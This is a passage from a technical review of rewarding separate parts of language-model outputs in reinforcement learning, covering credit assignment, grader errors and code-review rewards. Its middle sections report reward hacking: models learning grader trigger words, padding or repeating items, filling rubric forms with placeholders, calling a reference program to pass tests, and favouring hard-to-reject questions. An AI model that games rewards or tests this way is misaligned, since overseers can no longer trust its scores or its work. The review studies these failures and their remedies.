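Xu and colleagues compared the learned ratings with uniform and random ones. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, a four-billion-parameter model followed every instruction in 83.4% of prompts before training. After training, it did so in 85.2% with learned ratings, 83.0% with uniform ones and 70.4% with random ones. Assigning credit badly can therefore lower scores by more than assigning it well raises them. The pattern was weaker on AdvancedIF, the benchmark from Meta described earlier, where the model scored 47.5% with learned ratings, 47.3%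 with uniform ones and 46.5% with random ones.

The effect of credit placement also depends on how the criteria are combined into a reward. A Llama model scored 70.6% on IFEval before this training. When rewarded for the share of criteria it met, it fell to 68.2% with uniform credit but rose to 74.5% with token-level credit. With an all-or-nothing reward, it reached 76.2% with uniform credit and 79.5%, the best result, with token-level credit. For this model, the choice between partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward mattered more than credit placement.

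Normalizing token rewards within a response also rewards or penalizes tokens that are irrelevant to the criterion. Suppose 10 of 100 tokens are fully relevant and the rest are irrelevant. If the response meets the criterion, the mean token reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the relevant tokens get an advantage of +3 and the others get −0.33. If the response breaks the criterion, the signs reverse, and the 90 irrelevant tokens get a small positive advantage because other tokens broke the criterion. The ordinary advantage usually outweighs this effect, but normalization still introduces a new error into a method meant to fix misassigned credit.

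### From the answer back to the reasoning

Many models reason before they fill in a structured answer, and they make most of their decisions while reasoning. By the time a model enters "50" in a weight field, it has usually already written that the product weighs about 50 grams. Assigning credit only to the field therefore misses the reasoning that led to that value.

Li and colleagues designed AnchorCredit for this case. Their main task is to predict the packaged weight, the dimensions and the foldability of products sold online, given a picture and a description. The method has four steps:

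1. It calculates a separate advantage for each of the three components.
2. It measures how much attention the model pays to each reasoning sentence when it writes each answer. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, and the program can read off its strength.)
3. It links a sentence to the components whose answers attend to it most, provided that they stand out clearly from the rest. If the linked components have advantages with opposite signs, only the strongest link counts.
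4. It gives each sentence the advantage of its component. Sentences without a clear link keep the ordinary GRPO advantage.

In one example, the model estimated that a pair of earbuds weighed 50 grams (the true value was 40), greatly underestimated the package's size, and correctly said that it couldn't be folded. The output did well overall, so GRPO gave every sentence an advantage of +1.62. AnchorCredit gave the sentences about weight +1.68, those about folding +0.72 and those about dimensions −0.30.

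To check AnchorCredit's links between sentences and components, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra label 7,807 sentences. Terra's labels confirmed 95% of AnchorCredit's links, and AnchorCredit found 60% of the links that Terra did. Matching keywords such as "grams" was just as precise but found only 49%. A good association may be enough for assigning credit, even though strong attention doesn't prove that a sentence caused the answer.

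The next table compares placements for a four-billion-parameter model. Errors are summed in absolute value and given as a percentage of the sum of the true values, so lower is better.

| Where component credit goes | Weight error | Dimension error | Foldability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary GRPO) | 30.86 | 22.48 | 89.55 |
| Answer values only | 30.80 | 21.88 | 89.39 |
| Reasoning only | 25.27 | 19.90 | 92.54 |
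| Both | 25.12 | 19.68 | 91.31 |

Crediting only the answer values matches the reward to the output's structure most literally, but it performs about the same as ordinary GRPO. Nearly all of the gain comes from crediting the reasoning, which isn't one of the components. CSPO could succeed without crediting reasoning because its models write the table directly, so they decide on each component as they write its tokens.

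### How well the gain holds up

Each row of that table comes from a single training run. Li and colleagues also trained ordinary GRPO and the full AnchorCredit method with three random seeds each. The average weight error was 28.35 for GRPO and 26.10 for AnchorCredit, an improvement of 2.25 points, compared with 5.74 in the single runs.

The averages include the seed used in the table. If its results were included unchanged, the other two seeds average (3 × 28.35 − 30.86)/2 = 27.1 for GRPO and (3 × 26.10 − 25.12)/2 = 26.6 for AnchorCredit, a difference of half a point. For dimensions the difference almost disappears, at 20.6 against 20.4. The original GRPO run was apparently unlucky. This also weakens the comparison between answer values and reasoning, because a gap of five points between two single runs is not much larger than the difference between GRPO's own seeds. The exception is foldability,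 which gains about 1.7 points on the other two seeds, as it did on the first. It also has the smallest weight of the components, so the total should contradict its advantage most often.

Results on other tasks vary:

- In tracking what a customer has asked for during a conversation, AnchorCredit raised the share of entirely correct records from 75.3% to 81.3%. The gain was 6.0 points for records with more than three fields and 2.1 points for shorter ones. That fits the derivation, although longer records may differ in other ways.
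- In extracting the participants in news events, all four measures were too close to call.
- In estimating the fat, carbohydrate and protein in a photographed meal, on a dataset called Nutrition5k, the average error fell from 35.0 to 33.1. With a different prompt, which placed fewer limits on how the model checked its work, it was 32.7 for both methods. Rewriting the prompt helped GRPO more than placing the credit did.

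The same experiments give mixed evidence for GDPO. On the product task it lowered the weight error from 30.9 to 26.2, but on Nutrition5k it did worse than ordinary GRPO, with an average error of 38.7 against 35.0. Adding AnchorCredit to GDPO on the product task lowered the weight error by another 1.2 points and raised foldability F1 by 3.6. Both methods normalize the scores separately, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of placement than the comparison in *CSPO* does, though again with only one training run per method.

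### When one part affects another

Sending a score only to its own tokens assumes that no other tokens influenced it. But a language model writes from left to right, and everything it has written can affect what comes next. If a review's explanation misdescribes a fault and the review then proposes a useless fix, the explanation is partly responsible for the fix. A method that keeps each field's score within that field would never apply the fix's low score to the explanation. Unlike the noise in a summed reward, this error doesn't average out with more samples.

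In principle, a token should get credit for every score it can influence and for no others. If an output lists independent findings, each finding's tokens should get only that finding's score. If it gives an explanation followed by a fix, the explanation's tokens should get both scores and the fix's tokens should get only the fix's score. A developer who doesn't know which parts depend on each other has to choose between using the total, which includes irrelevant scores, and using each part's own score, which may leave out relevant ones.

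*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem for reasoning steps, where a later step may repair an early error and a sound step may still lead to failure. The method therefore gives local scores much less weight than the outcome. In mathematics, every token receives 3.0 for a correct final answer, while a judgment on one step in a five-step solution adds or subtracts only 0.1, so a faulty step in a correct solution still gets 2.9. Steps after the first faulty one get no local score. The method improved AIME results by up to 8.1% over GRPO in half as many training steps.

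That advice may be too cautious for outputs made of parallel parts. In CSPO, Yang, Lan and colleagues varied how much weight went to the component rewards and how much to the overall reward. With only the overall reward, 42.0% of tables were fully correct. The share rose to 43.6% with 30% of the weight on the components, 44.8% with 50% and 45.2% with 70%, then fell to 44.7% with all the weight on the components. How much the outcome should dominate probably depends on how much the parts depend on each other.

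Omissions are harder for every method that assigns credit to tokens. If a review never mentions the log file, it has no tokens for that finding, so a penalty for omitting it can't be assigned to specific tokens. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a criterion requires a response to begin with "My Answer:", but the response begins with "Answer:". Their second model rates every token of that response as nearly irrelevant, because the error is the missing word "My". In CSPO, a missing caption leaves no caption tokens, so only the overall reward can discourage the omission. Part of a code reviewer's reward therefore has to apply to the whole output.

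### What theory says about need

The experiments suggest that placement can help, but whether it is ever necessary is a theoretical question. The closest match in theory is a family of problems called combinatorial bandits. In each round, a learner picks K items from a list of d. An opponent has assigned each item a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss is the sum over the items it picked. The learner's regret is how much more it loses over T rounds than the best fixed set of K items would have. The question is how much seeing each chosen item's loss, rather than only the sum, reduces regret.

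In *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2014) proved that when a learner sees a separate loss for each item, the best possible worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(KdT). They conjectured a rate of K√(dT) for a learner that sees only the sum. In *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization*, Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2017) disproved the conjecture and showed that the rate is K^(3/2)√(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

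Dividing the regret by T gives the average regret per round. To bring that average down to a small ε, the learner needs on the order of Kd/ε² rounds with separate losses and K³d/ε² with only the sum, which is K² times as many. For ten components that is a factor of 100, far more than the 5.5 in the normal model above. The gap can be this wide partly because an opponent may make the losses rise and fall together, in which case the variance of their sum grows in proportion to K², rather than K as it would if they were independent.

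These theorems assume that the loss is a plain sum, that the same d items are available in every round, and that an opponent may choose the losses to make learning as hard as possible. A language model starts with a good prior over which findings are plausible, and what it learns from one program carries over to others. The factor of 100 is therefore a worst case, not a forecast. Even under these assumptions, a learner that sees only the sum eventually learns, but it takes longer.

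Outputs whose parts depend on each other need a different model, in which each step changes the situation for later steps. Results for this case are mixed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from the total reward of a sequence needs at most polynomially more data than learning from a reward at every step, so the extra data grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps. The theorem applies to learning from a fixed collection of existing sequences. It assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the learner's candidate reward functions include the true one, and that the collection covers the situations and actions a good policy would encounter. These can be covered by steps from different sequences, so the collection need not contain a complete good sequence.

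*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data, as GRPO does. It shows that the number of sequences needed to come within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to CH³/ε², where H is the number of steps and C measures how hard it is to cover everything that the possible policies might do. This result assumes that C is moderate and that the learner's function classes can represent the true rewards and values. It also requires a further technical condition on those classes, except when each action fully determines the next situation, as when a model adds a token to a text. The paper also describes problems in which a learner that sees only the total reward needs exponentially more sequences than one that sees every step's reward. Those problems must violate at least one of the conditions for the first result.

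So whether efficient learning requires component feedback depends largely on coverage. A model that finds each fault in a program fairly often can learn efficiently without it, even if the model rarely finds every fault in one review. Component feedback may be necessary if the model has almost no chance of finding one particular fault.

Both theorems are about algorithms that use many totals to infer what each step was worth. GRPO instead spreads each total over the output's tokens, so neither theorem applies to it. In both theorems, the total also includes every step's reward, so neither covers a binary reward that depends only on a code review's recommendation.

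## Errors and loopholes in component graders

A finer reward needs more judgments, and graders get some of them wrong. A program can compare a code review's recommendation with a reference answer almost without error, but deciding whether an explanation describes a fault correctly usually takes a language model. Each extra component gives that grader another chance to make a mistake, and the model being trained can learn to exploit some of those mistakes.

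### The arithmetic of grader error

When a grader wrongly rejects correct components, a perfect output loses more reward on average under all-or-nothing scoring than under partial credit, and the all-or-nothing loss grows with the number of components, as in the earlier calculation for instruction following. If the grader accepts each correct component 95% of the time, independently, a perfect output with ten components passes the all-or-nothing check about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with twenty passes about 36% of the time. Under partial credit, the average reward is 0.95 in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for ten components.

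This favours partial credit, but less clearly than it seems. Suppose the grader also accepts 5% of wrong components, and compare a perfect output with one that has a single error among its ten components:

| Reward | Perfect output scores higher | Tie | Flawed output scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Partial credit | 70% | 23% | 7% |

Partial credit ranks more pairs correctly, but it also reverses more of them. The all-or-nothing reward mostly loses information by giving both outputs 0.

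The assumption of independent errors is roughly right for at least one good grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a grader that marked 95.0% of criteria correctly and got every criterion right in 87.3% of responses. With about 3.15 criteria per response, the expected figure would be 85% if errors were independent. Before training, the same model marked 71.7% of criteria correctly. It graded 52% of responses without a mistake, compared with the 35% expected if errors were independent, so its errors were concentrated in some responses.

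### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates grader errors by whether a model can learn to cause them. An error is random if it depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response, such as a keyword the model can learn to include.

Random errors shrink the training signal by the factor

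$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of correct ones that it rejects. In the example above, J is 0.90 for each component, so partial credit keeps 90% of the difference between a right component and a wrong one. The all-or-nothing reward keeps 0.60 − 0.03 = 57% of the difference between the perfect output and the flawed one. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes both figures.)

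Models can tolerate a lot of random error, though the amount varies. In one mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed. Systematic errors can do far more damage. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time was not worth learning. These experiments graded single final answers, but a component grader can have a trigger for each component.

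Averaging several gradings of the same response removes few of a consistent grader's errors. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, so its errors usually recur in every run. But the model being trained can't always exploit a recurring error, because the error may depend on a quirk of one response that it can't reproduce in others.

It also matters whether a grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A developer who replaces a rule-based outcome check with model-graded components may therefore swap wrongful rejections, which mostly slow learning, for wrongful acceptances, which training can reinforce.

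### How errors grow during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this reinforcement in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using a rubric for each question and either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). On the model's medical responses from before this training, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and the strong one 4.8%, judged against a panel of three more capable models.

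Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. The rise is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level, because newly credited criteria would include many borderline cases even without exploitation. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

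Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 33% of them, the criterion had two requirements and the response met only one. In another 21%, the response merely mentioned the right topic. In a programming example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a criterion required merging similar tests into parameterized ones. GPT-5.4 detected some parameterized tests, missed the repetitive ones that remained, and marked the criterion as met. Such errors favor finer scoring, because a designer can split a compound criterion into parts that are easier to check.

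### Filling in the form

A grader that checks for structure can reward a response with almost no content. The SEVA scores, which mostly measure whether the verifier has filled in its report, have this weakness by design. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in ordinary rubrics, many of which repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and, every 20 steps, had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to separate test questions.

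On science questions, the stronger grader's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, while the training reward averaged 95% over the last 200 steps. By then the responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. On medical questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 31% to 28% after step 240, while the training grader's score for the same responses kept rising, to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the graders could not make one score fall while the other rose.

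Their remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every output in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward on many steps. Dropping half the criteria raised the average late score from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. This slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a model that scored higher than either late average, but the peak was visible only in the stronger grader's scores.

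### Padding and repetition

When a reward counts how many reference items an output covers, the model can raise its reward by adding items. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that critiques other models' answers and was rewarded for recall, the share of human critiques that its own critiques covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, so the reward rose while benchmark results got worse. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to list many emotion words, since each extra word might match the reference and synonyms carried no penalty. One of the length penalties the paper adds cuts the reward to a third when the list is three times as long as the reference.

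F1 should discourage padding because it penalizes wrong items, but late in training the critique model repeated identical critiques, and its component reward rose while its outcome reward fell. A grader that credits every copy would allow this. Suppose a model writes four critiques and only one matches any of the four human critiques. Precision and recall are both 1/4, so F1 is 0.25. Adding nine copies of the matching critique raises precision to 10/13 and F1 to 0.38 with no new content, even though recall is unchanged. The developers told the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

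The same thing can happen with individual words. In *CoRe* (2026), a model rewrote search queries for a video service, and a relevance model with a mild bias towards word overlap graded the results. The rewriting model learned to add clauses that named several things the user might have meant. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a score for repeated word sequences in stories rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training with rubric rewards. It was 7.5 with the paper's own method, which compares outputs in pairs and varies the rubric over time.

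The aggregation rule affects how soon exploiting a loophole raises the reward. Suppose one of ten components has a loophole. With an equally weighted sum, exploiting it adds 0.1 to the reward regardless of how the other components score. With an all-or-nothing reward, exploiting it helps only if the other nine pass. If they pass independently, this happens 1% of the time when each has a 60% chance of passing and 63% of the time when each has a 95% chance. An all-or-nothing reward therefore protects against exploitation by a weak model much better than by a strong one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added reward component gives the model something new to exploit. It also cites work in which using the minimum of future step rewards instead of their sum substantially reduced exploitation.

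### Better marks for worse answers

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse output, because a rubric can't list everything that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with their strong grader. Three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without a rubric.

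On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A likely reason is that the rubrics put 90% of their weight on things an answer should include and only 9% on errors to avoid or facts to verify. The trained model met 42.5% of the first type of criterion, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second type than before. Most of the aggregation rules showed the same gap when applied to the payment-page review with three invented faults. The link between the rubrics' balance and the decline is a correlation, and each condition had only one training run.

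### More reliable rubric rewards

Yu and colleagues designed their method, RLR³, to leave fewer grading errors for a model to exploit. It trains models that answer questions about images and grades each criterion in one of two ways. If a program can check the criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value, such as a time or a number, from the response, and the program compares it with the correct value. Otherwise, a language model compares the response with a reference text and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

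The method also withholds the correct value from the model that copies out the response's value, so that model can't supply an answer that the response lacks. For the same reason, neither form of grading includes the image. The final reward is a weighted sum, but it is set to 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so good marks on minor points can't make up for a major failure.

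To test the grader, Yu and colleagues created 250 responses for each of four kinds of failure. The table shows two of these: analyses that never commit to a final answer and responses written to fool the grader.

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| With the image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
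| With correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Without program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The four graders are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only those would see no reason to prefer the full design. The graders differ modestly on responses that a model might find during training, and the full design still gives a lot of undeserved credit.

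The model averaged 73.5% over 15 benchmarks before training. Training with RLR³ on three different datasets raised the average to 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2%, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% for a reward based on the final answer alone. For every run, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which inflates the scores for both methods. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of component scoring, since RLR³ adds the gate and rescales scores within each group.

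Designers can also test the criteria before training. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the person who writes a criterion grades a response by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the grader flagged the phrase "his heart". A more precise definition of alliteration fixed the error.

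### Checking only the likeliest failure

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a grader that finds one wrong component doesn't need to check the others. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this. A second model, the critic, reads the output and names something that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography, and an external checker tests only that point. The output passes unless the checker confirms the error, in which case the critic is rewarded. The method trains both the critic and the model that wrote the output on pairs of successes and failures, using Direct Preference Optimization instead of GRPO.

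The main experiment used eight-sentence biographies of 50 people. The figures for the eight-billion-parameter model are:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Fact checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Single score from a reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Likeliest errors checked | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

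RLAC matched exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the fact checks, each of which gave a binary reward. This is evidence that a grader doesn't have to score every component. However, the count excludes the compute used to train and run the critic, which proposed four points to check per biography.

The critic has to keep learning. In a test with a smaller model, 82.5% of facts were correct after training with a fixed critic, slightly more than the 81.7% with a learning critic. But the model reached that share by writing less. Correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the fixed critic, and rose to 21.6 with the learning critic. By the end, only about 19% of the facts that the fixed critic flagged were wrong, little better than the 18% or so expected from picking facts in the test biographies at random. About 40% of the facts that the learning critic flagged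 were wrong. The checker also has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its level before training.

In code generation, RLAC also did slightly better than running a full set of tests, averaging 53.2 against 52.3 for one model and 56.6 against 55.9 for another. It ran 97.5% fewer tests, but much of that reduction came from using 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000.

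### What grading costs

Grading each component separately in a group of eight outputs with ten components each requires 80 verdicts, while an outcome reward requires eight. The amount of extra grading work depends on how the developer requests the verdicts. Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al. both have the grader mark all of an output's criteria in a single call, so it reads each output only once.

For example, suppose a training run produces 100,000 outputs. Each call requires the grader to read 2,000 tokens, and each verdict takes 50 tokens to write. At the prices that Yang and colleagues list for their two graders, the cost would be:

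| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per output | $33 | $675 |
| Ten verdicts in one call | $60 | $1,350 |
| Ten verdicts in ten calls | $330 | $6,750 |

Scoring ten components in one call costs about twice as much as one overall verdict, while switching to the better grader costs more than 20 times as much. If a program can check the outcome, as it can for the label in a SEVA report, the outcome reward costs almost nothing. For open-ended outputs, the main expense is a grader good enough to resist exploitation, and a single overall verdict may need such a grader too.

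### The case for separate scores

Supporters of component scoring have two replies to these problems. The first is that separate scores make exploitation easier to detect. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that a single overall score shows little about why a model succeeded or failed. Shan and Shao likewise value rubrics because people can audit each criterion.

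The experiments partly support this. With separate marks, Mahmoud and colleagues could identify which types of criteria the weak grader wrongly credited, and Yang and colleagues could establish that the training grader's errors were almost always too generous, with wrongful rejections never above 3.1% of criteria. But both groups needed a stronger grader's marks for comparison. The training grader's own total kept rising while quality fell. In the medical experiment with the strong grader, judges without a rubric noticed a decline that judges with one missed.

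Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require component marks. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it. Across four runs, changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the gap reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel score's best point.

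The second reply is that a single score can be exploited too, and there is strong evidence for this. Gupta and Joshi trained against a grader that gave one right-or-wrong verdict per answer, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the grader accepted. In *Kevin* (2025), models that wrote programs for graphics chips learned to pass the tests by calling the reference program they were supposed to replace. GRPO can magnify such tricks on hard tasks because it gives a group's only success an especially large advantage. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model rewarded only for the final label cut its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some of them were practically meaningless.

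It is harder to say which type of reward is easier to exploit. In the biography experiment, the single-score reward model did much worse than checking every fact, and with four-sentence biographies it left the larger model less accurate than before training. But only the fact checker had access to Wikipedia, so the gap may be due more to access to evidence than to the number of scores.

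## Code review

Code review adds a difficulty because the model decides how many findings to write, whereas a SEVA report always has the same four parts. A review can contain no findings or twenty, each with a location, a description of the defect, a severity and a proposed fix. The reward has to encourage both good findings and the right number of them. Part of the reward has to apply to the whole review, because a missed defect has no tokens to penalize.

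### Rewards for a list of findings

The payment page has three faults, and three reviews of it report different findings. The balanced review reports the skipped item and the unsafe query, omits the log file and includes one false alarm. The cautious review reports only the skipped item. The padded review reports all three faults and six false alarms. Precision is the share of a review's findings that are real, and recall is the share of the real faults that it reports.

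| Review | Correct findings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Padded | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The padded review ranks first under a reward of one point per correct finding, the cautious review under precision (the average quality per finding), and the balanced review under F1.

Under F1, adding a finding raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. With t correct findings among n reported and N real faults, F1 equals 2t/(n + N). Adding a finding that has probability p of describing a new fault changes the expected F1 to 2(t + p)/(n + 1 + N), which is higher if p > t/(n + N). The threshold is one in three for the balanced review, but only 5% for a weak reviewer with an F1 of 0.10, so F1 rewards weak reviewers for guessing.

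A fixed penalty for each false alarm avoids this. If a correct finding adds 1 to the reward and a false alarm subtracts c, the model raises its expected reward by reporting any finding whose probability of being correct is above c/(1 + c), however good the rest of the review is. The threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 20% when c = 0.25. The designer can set c according to how much of a programmer's time a false alarm wastes.

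Neither formula weights findings by severity. If the weights are 5 for the unsafe query, 3 for the skipped item and 1 for the log file, a review that reports only the query has a weighted recall of 5/9, compared with 1/9 for one that reports only the log file. The weights should come from the reference list, because if the reward used the model's own severity labels, the model could raise its reward by calling every finding critical.

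A code change with no faults needs a separate scoring rule, because recall is undefined (0/0). The designer can give full marks to an empty review and zero to any other review.

### Incomplete reference lists

Measuring recall requires a list of the real faults, and human reviewers' comments, the obvious source, miss many of them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites findings that 54% of reviews at Mozilla missed bugs in the changes they approved and that only 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to possible defects. A model trained to match human comments would therefore learn to write mostly about things other than defects, and it would lose reward for reporting some real bugs that the humans overlooked.

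The choice of reference list also affects how good current reviewers appear. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). When the models saw only the changed lines, they found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) counts only bugs that people verified, and lets the reviewing agent explore the whole program. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had found before the change was merged and 64.2% of those found afterwards. Only the five findings that the agent ranked as most severe counted, which is another way to make padding useless.

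### PaperCritic

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed experiment on rewards for lists of findings. It trained a model to review scientific papers and then tested it on code. The dataset contains 23,215 review points on 989 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. People wrote 62% of them and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each point was sound and whether it was substantive. A point is sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises a moderate or significant doubt about one of the submission's main claims or the central evidence for it. Only 27% were both. On a sample of 226 points, GPT-5.4 agreed with three experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

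The trained model started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on the good points, Ryu and colleagues ran GRPO with six reviews per paper. The reward calculation has three steps:

1. Two grader models judge every point in the review for soundness and substance. Precision is the share of points that pass both.
2. A third model compares the points with the reference list of good points for that paper. Recall is the share of that list that the review covers, and each reference point counts only once.
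3. The program combines precision and recall into F1 and applies the resulting advantage to the whole review.

Precision here doesn't depend on the reference list, so a good point that no earlier reviewer made still counts in the model's favour.

The test covered 100 other papers, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. All figures are percentages averaged over papers, so F1 doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.

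| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |

Claude Opus 5 found far more of the reference points but also made many weak ones. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek's model could be due to the choice of test papers, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.75 to 12.62 points. The interval for its lead over Opus 5, 0.32 to 11.82, barely excludes zero. Ryu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Human experts preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's for five of seven papers.

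GPT-5.4 labelled the data, supplied the judgments that the soundness grader was trained to imitate, and graded the test. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the test instead, PaperCritic still led, with 44.4 against 33.3 for DeepSeek and 33.1 for Opus 5. The reference list may still bias the results, because GPT-5.2 wrote 73% of the points that GPT-5.4 judged good. Recall therefore partly measures how similar a model's points are to GPT-5.2's.

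### Removing parts of the reward

Ryu and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the reward removed or replaced.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No soundness check | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No substance check | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Precision from reference matches only | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

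Without recall in the reward, the model behaved like the cautious reviewer in the payment-page example, and without the soundness check it behaved like the padded one. The reward in the last row counts a point as correct only if it matches the reference list, as a reward based on human code review comments would, and it lowered F1 by almost 20 points.

The quality of the soundness grader mattered about as much as having one. The grader's scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at only 0.41, but they were good enough to train on. When Ryu and colleagues graded with the same small model without special training, the correlation was about zero and F1 fell to 19.7.

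The full reward also changed the model's style in a way that suggests a loophole. After reinforcement learning, 72% of its points contained the phrase "can you", as in a request for more evidence, compared with none after supervised fine-tuning. Points with the phrase were sound 15.5 percentage points more often than points without it, which gave the graders a reason to reward it. A question makes fewer factual claims than a criticism, so a grader has less to reject. In a code review, "can you confirm that this value is never empty?" would be similarly hard to reject, but it would leave the checking to the programmer.

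These results are only limited evidence that scoring each point separately is better than one overall judgment. Ryu and colleagues trained other versions with a reward for winning a comparison with a human review, a reward for word overlap with the reference points, and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse reviews. None exceeded an F1 of 23.7, far below PaperCritic's score, but only PaperCritic had been trained on the F1 used in the test. The comparison reward may also have been too easy to win. Based on the published shares, only about 12% of the human points were both sound and substantive, compared with 23% of the points the model wrote before reinforcement learning. If the model usually won, many groups would have been uninformative.

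### One score for the review or one per point

To test finer feedback, Ryu and colleagues trained another version that writes one point at a time. It sees the paper and its earlier points, then either adds a point or stops. GRPO compares several candidates for that next step, and each candidate receives its own reward:

- A point that matches a reference point not yet covered earns 1.
- A sound and substantive point that matches nothing earns 0.1.
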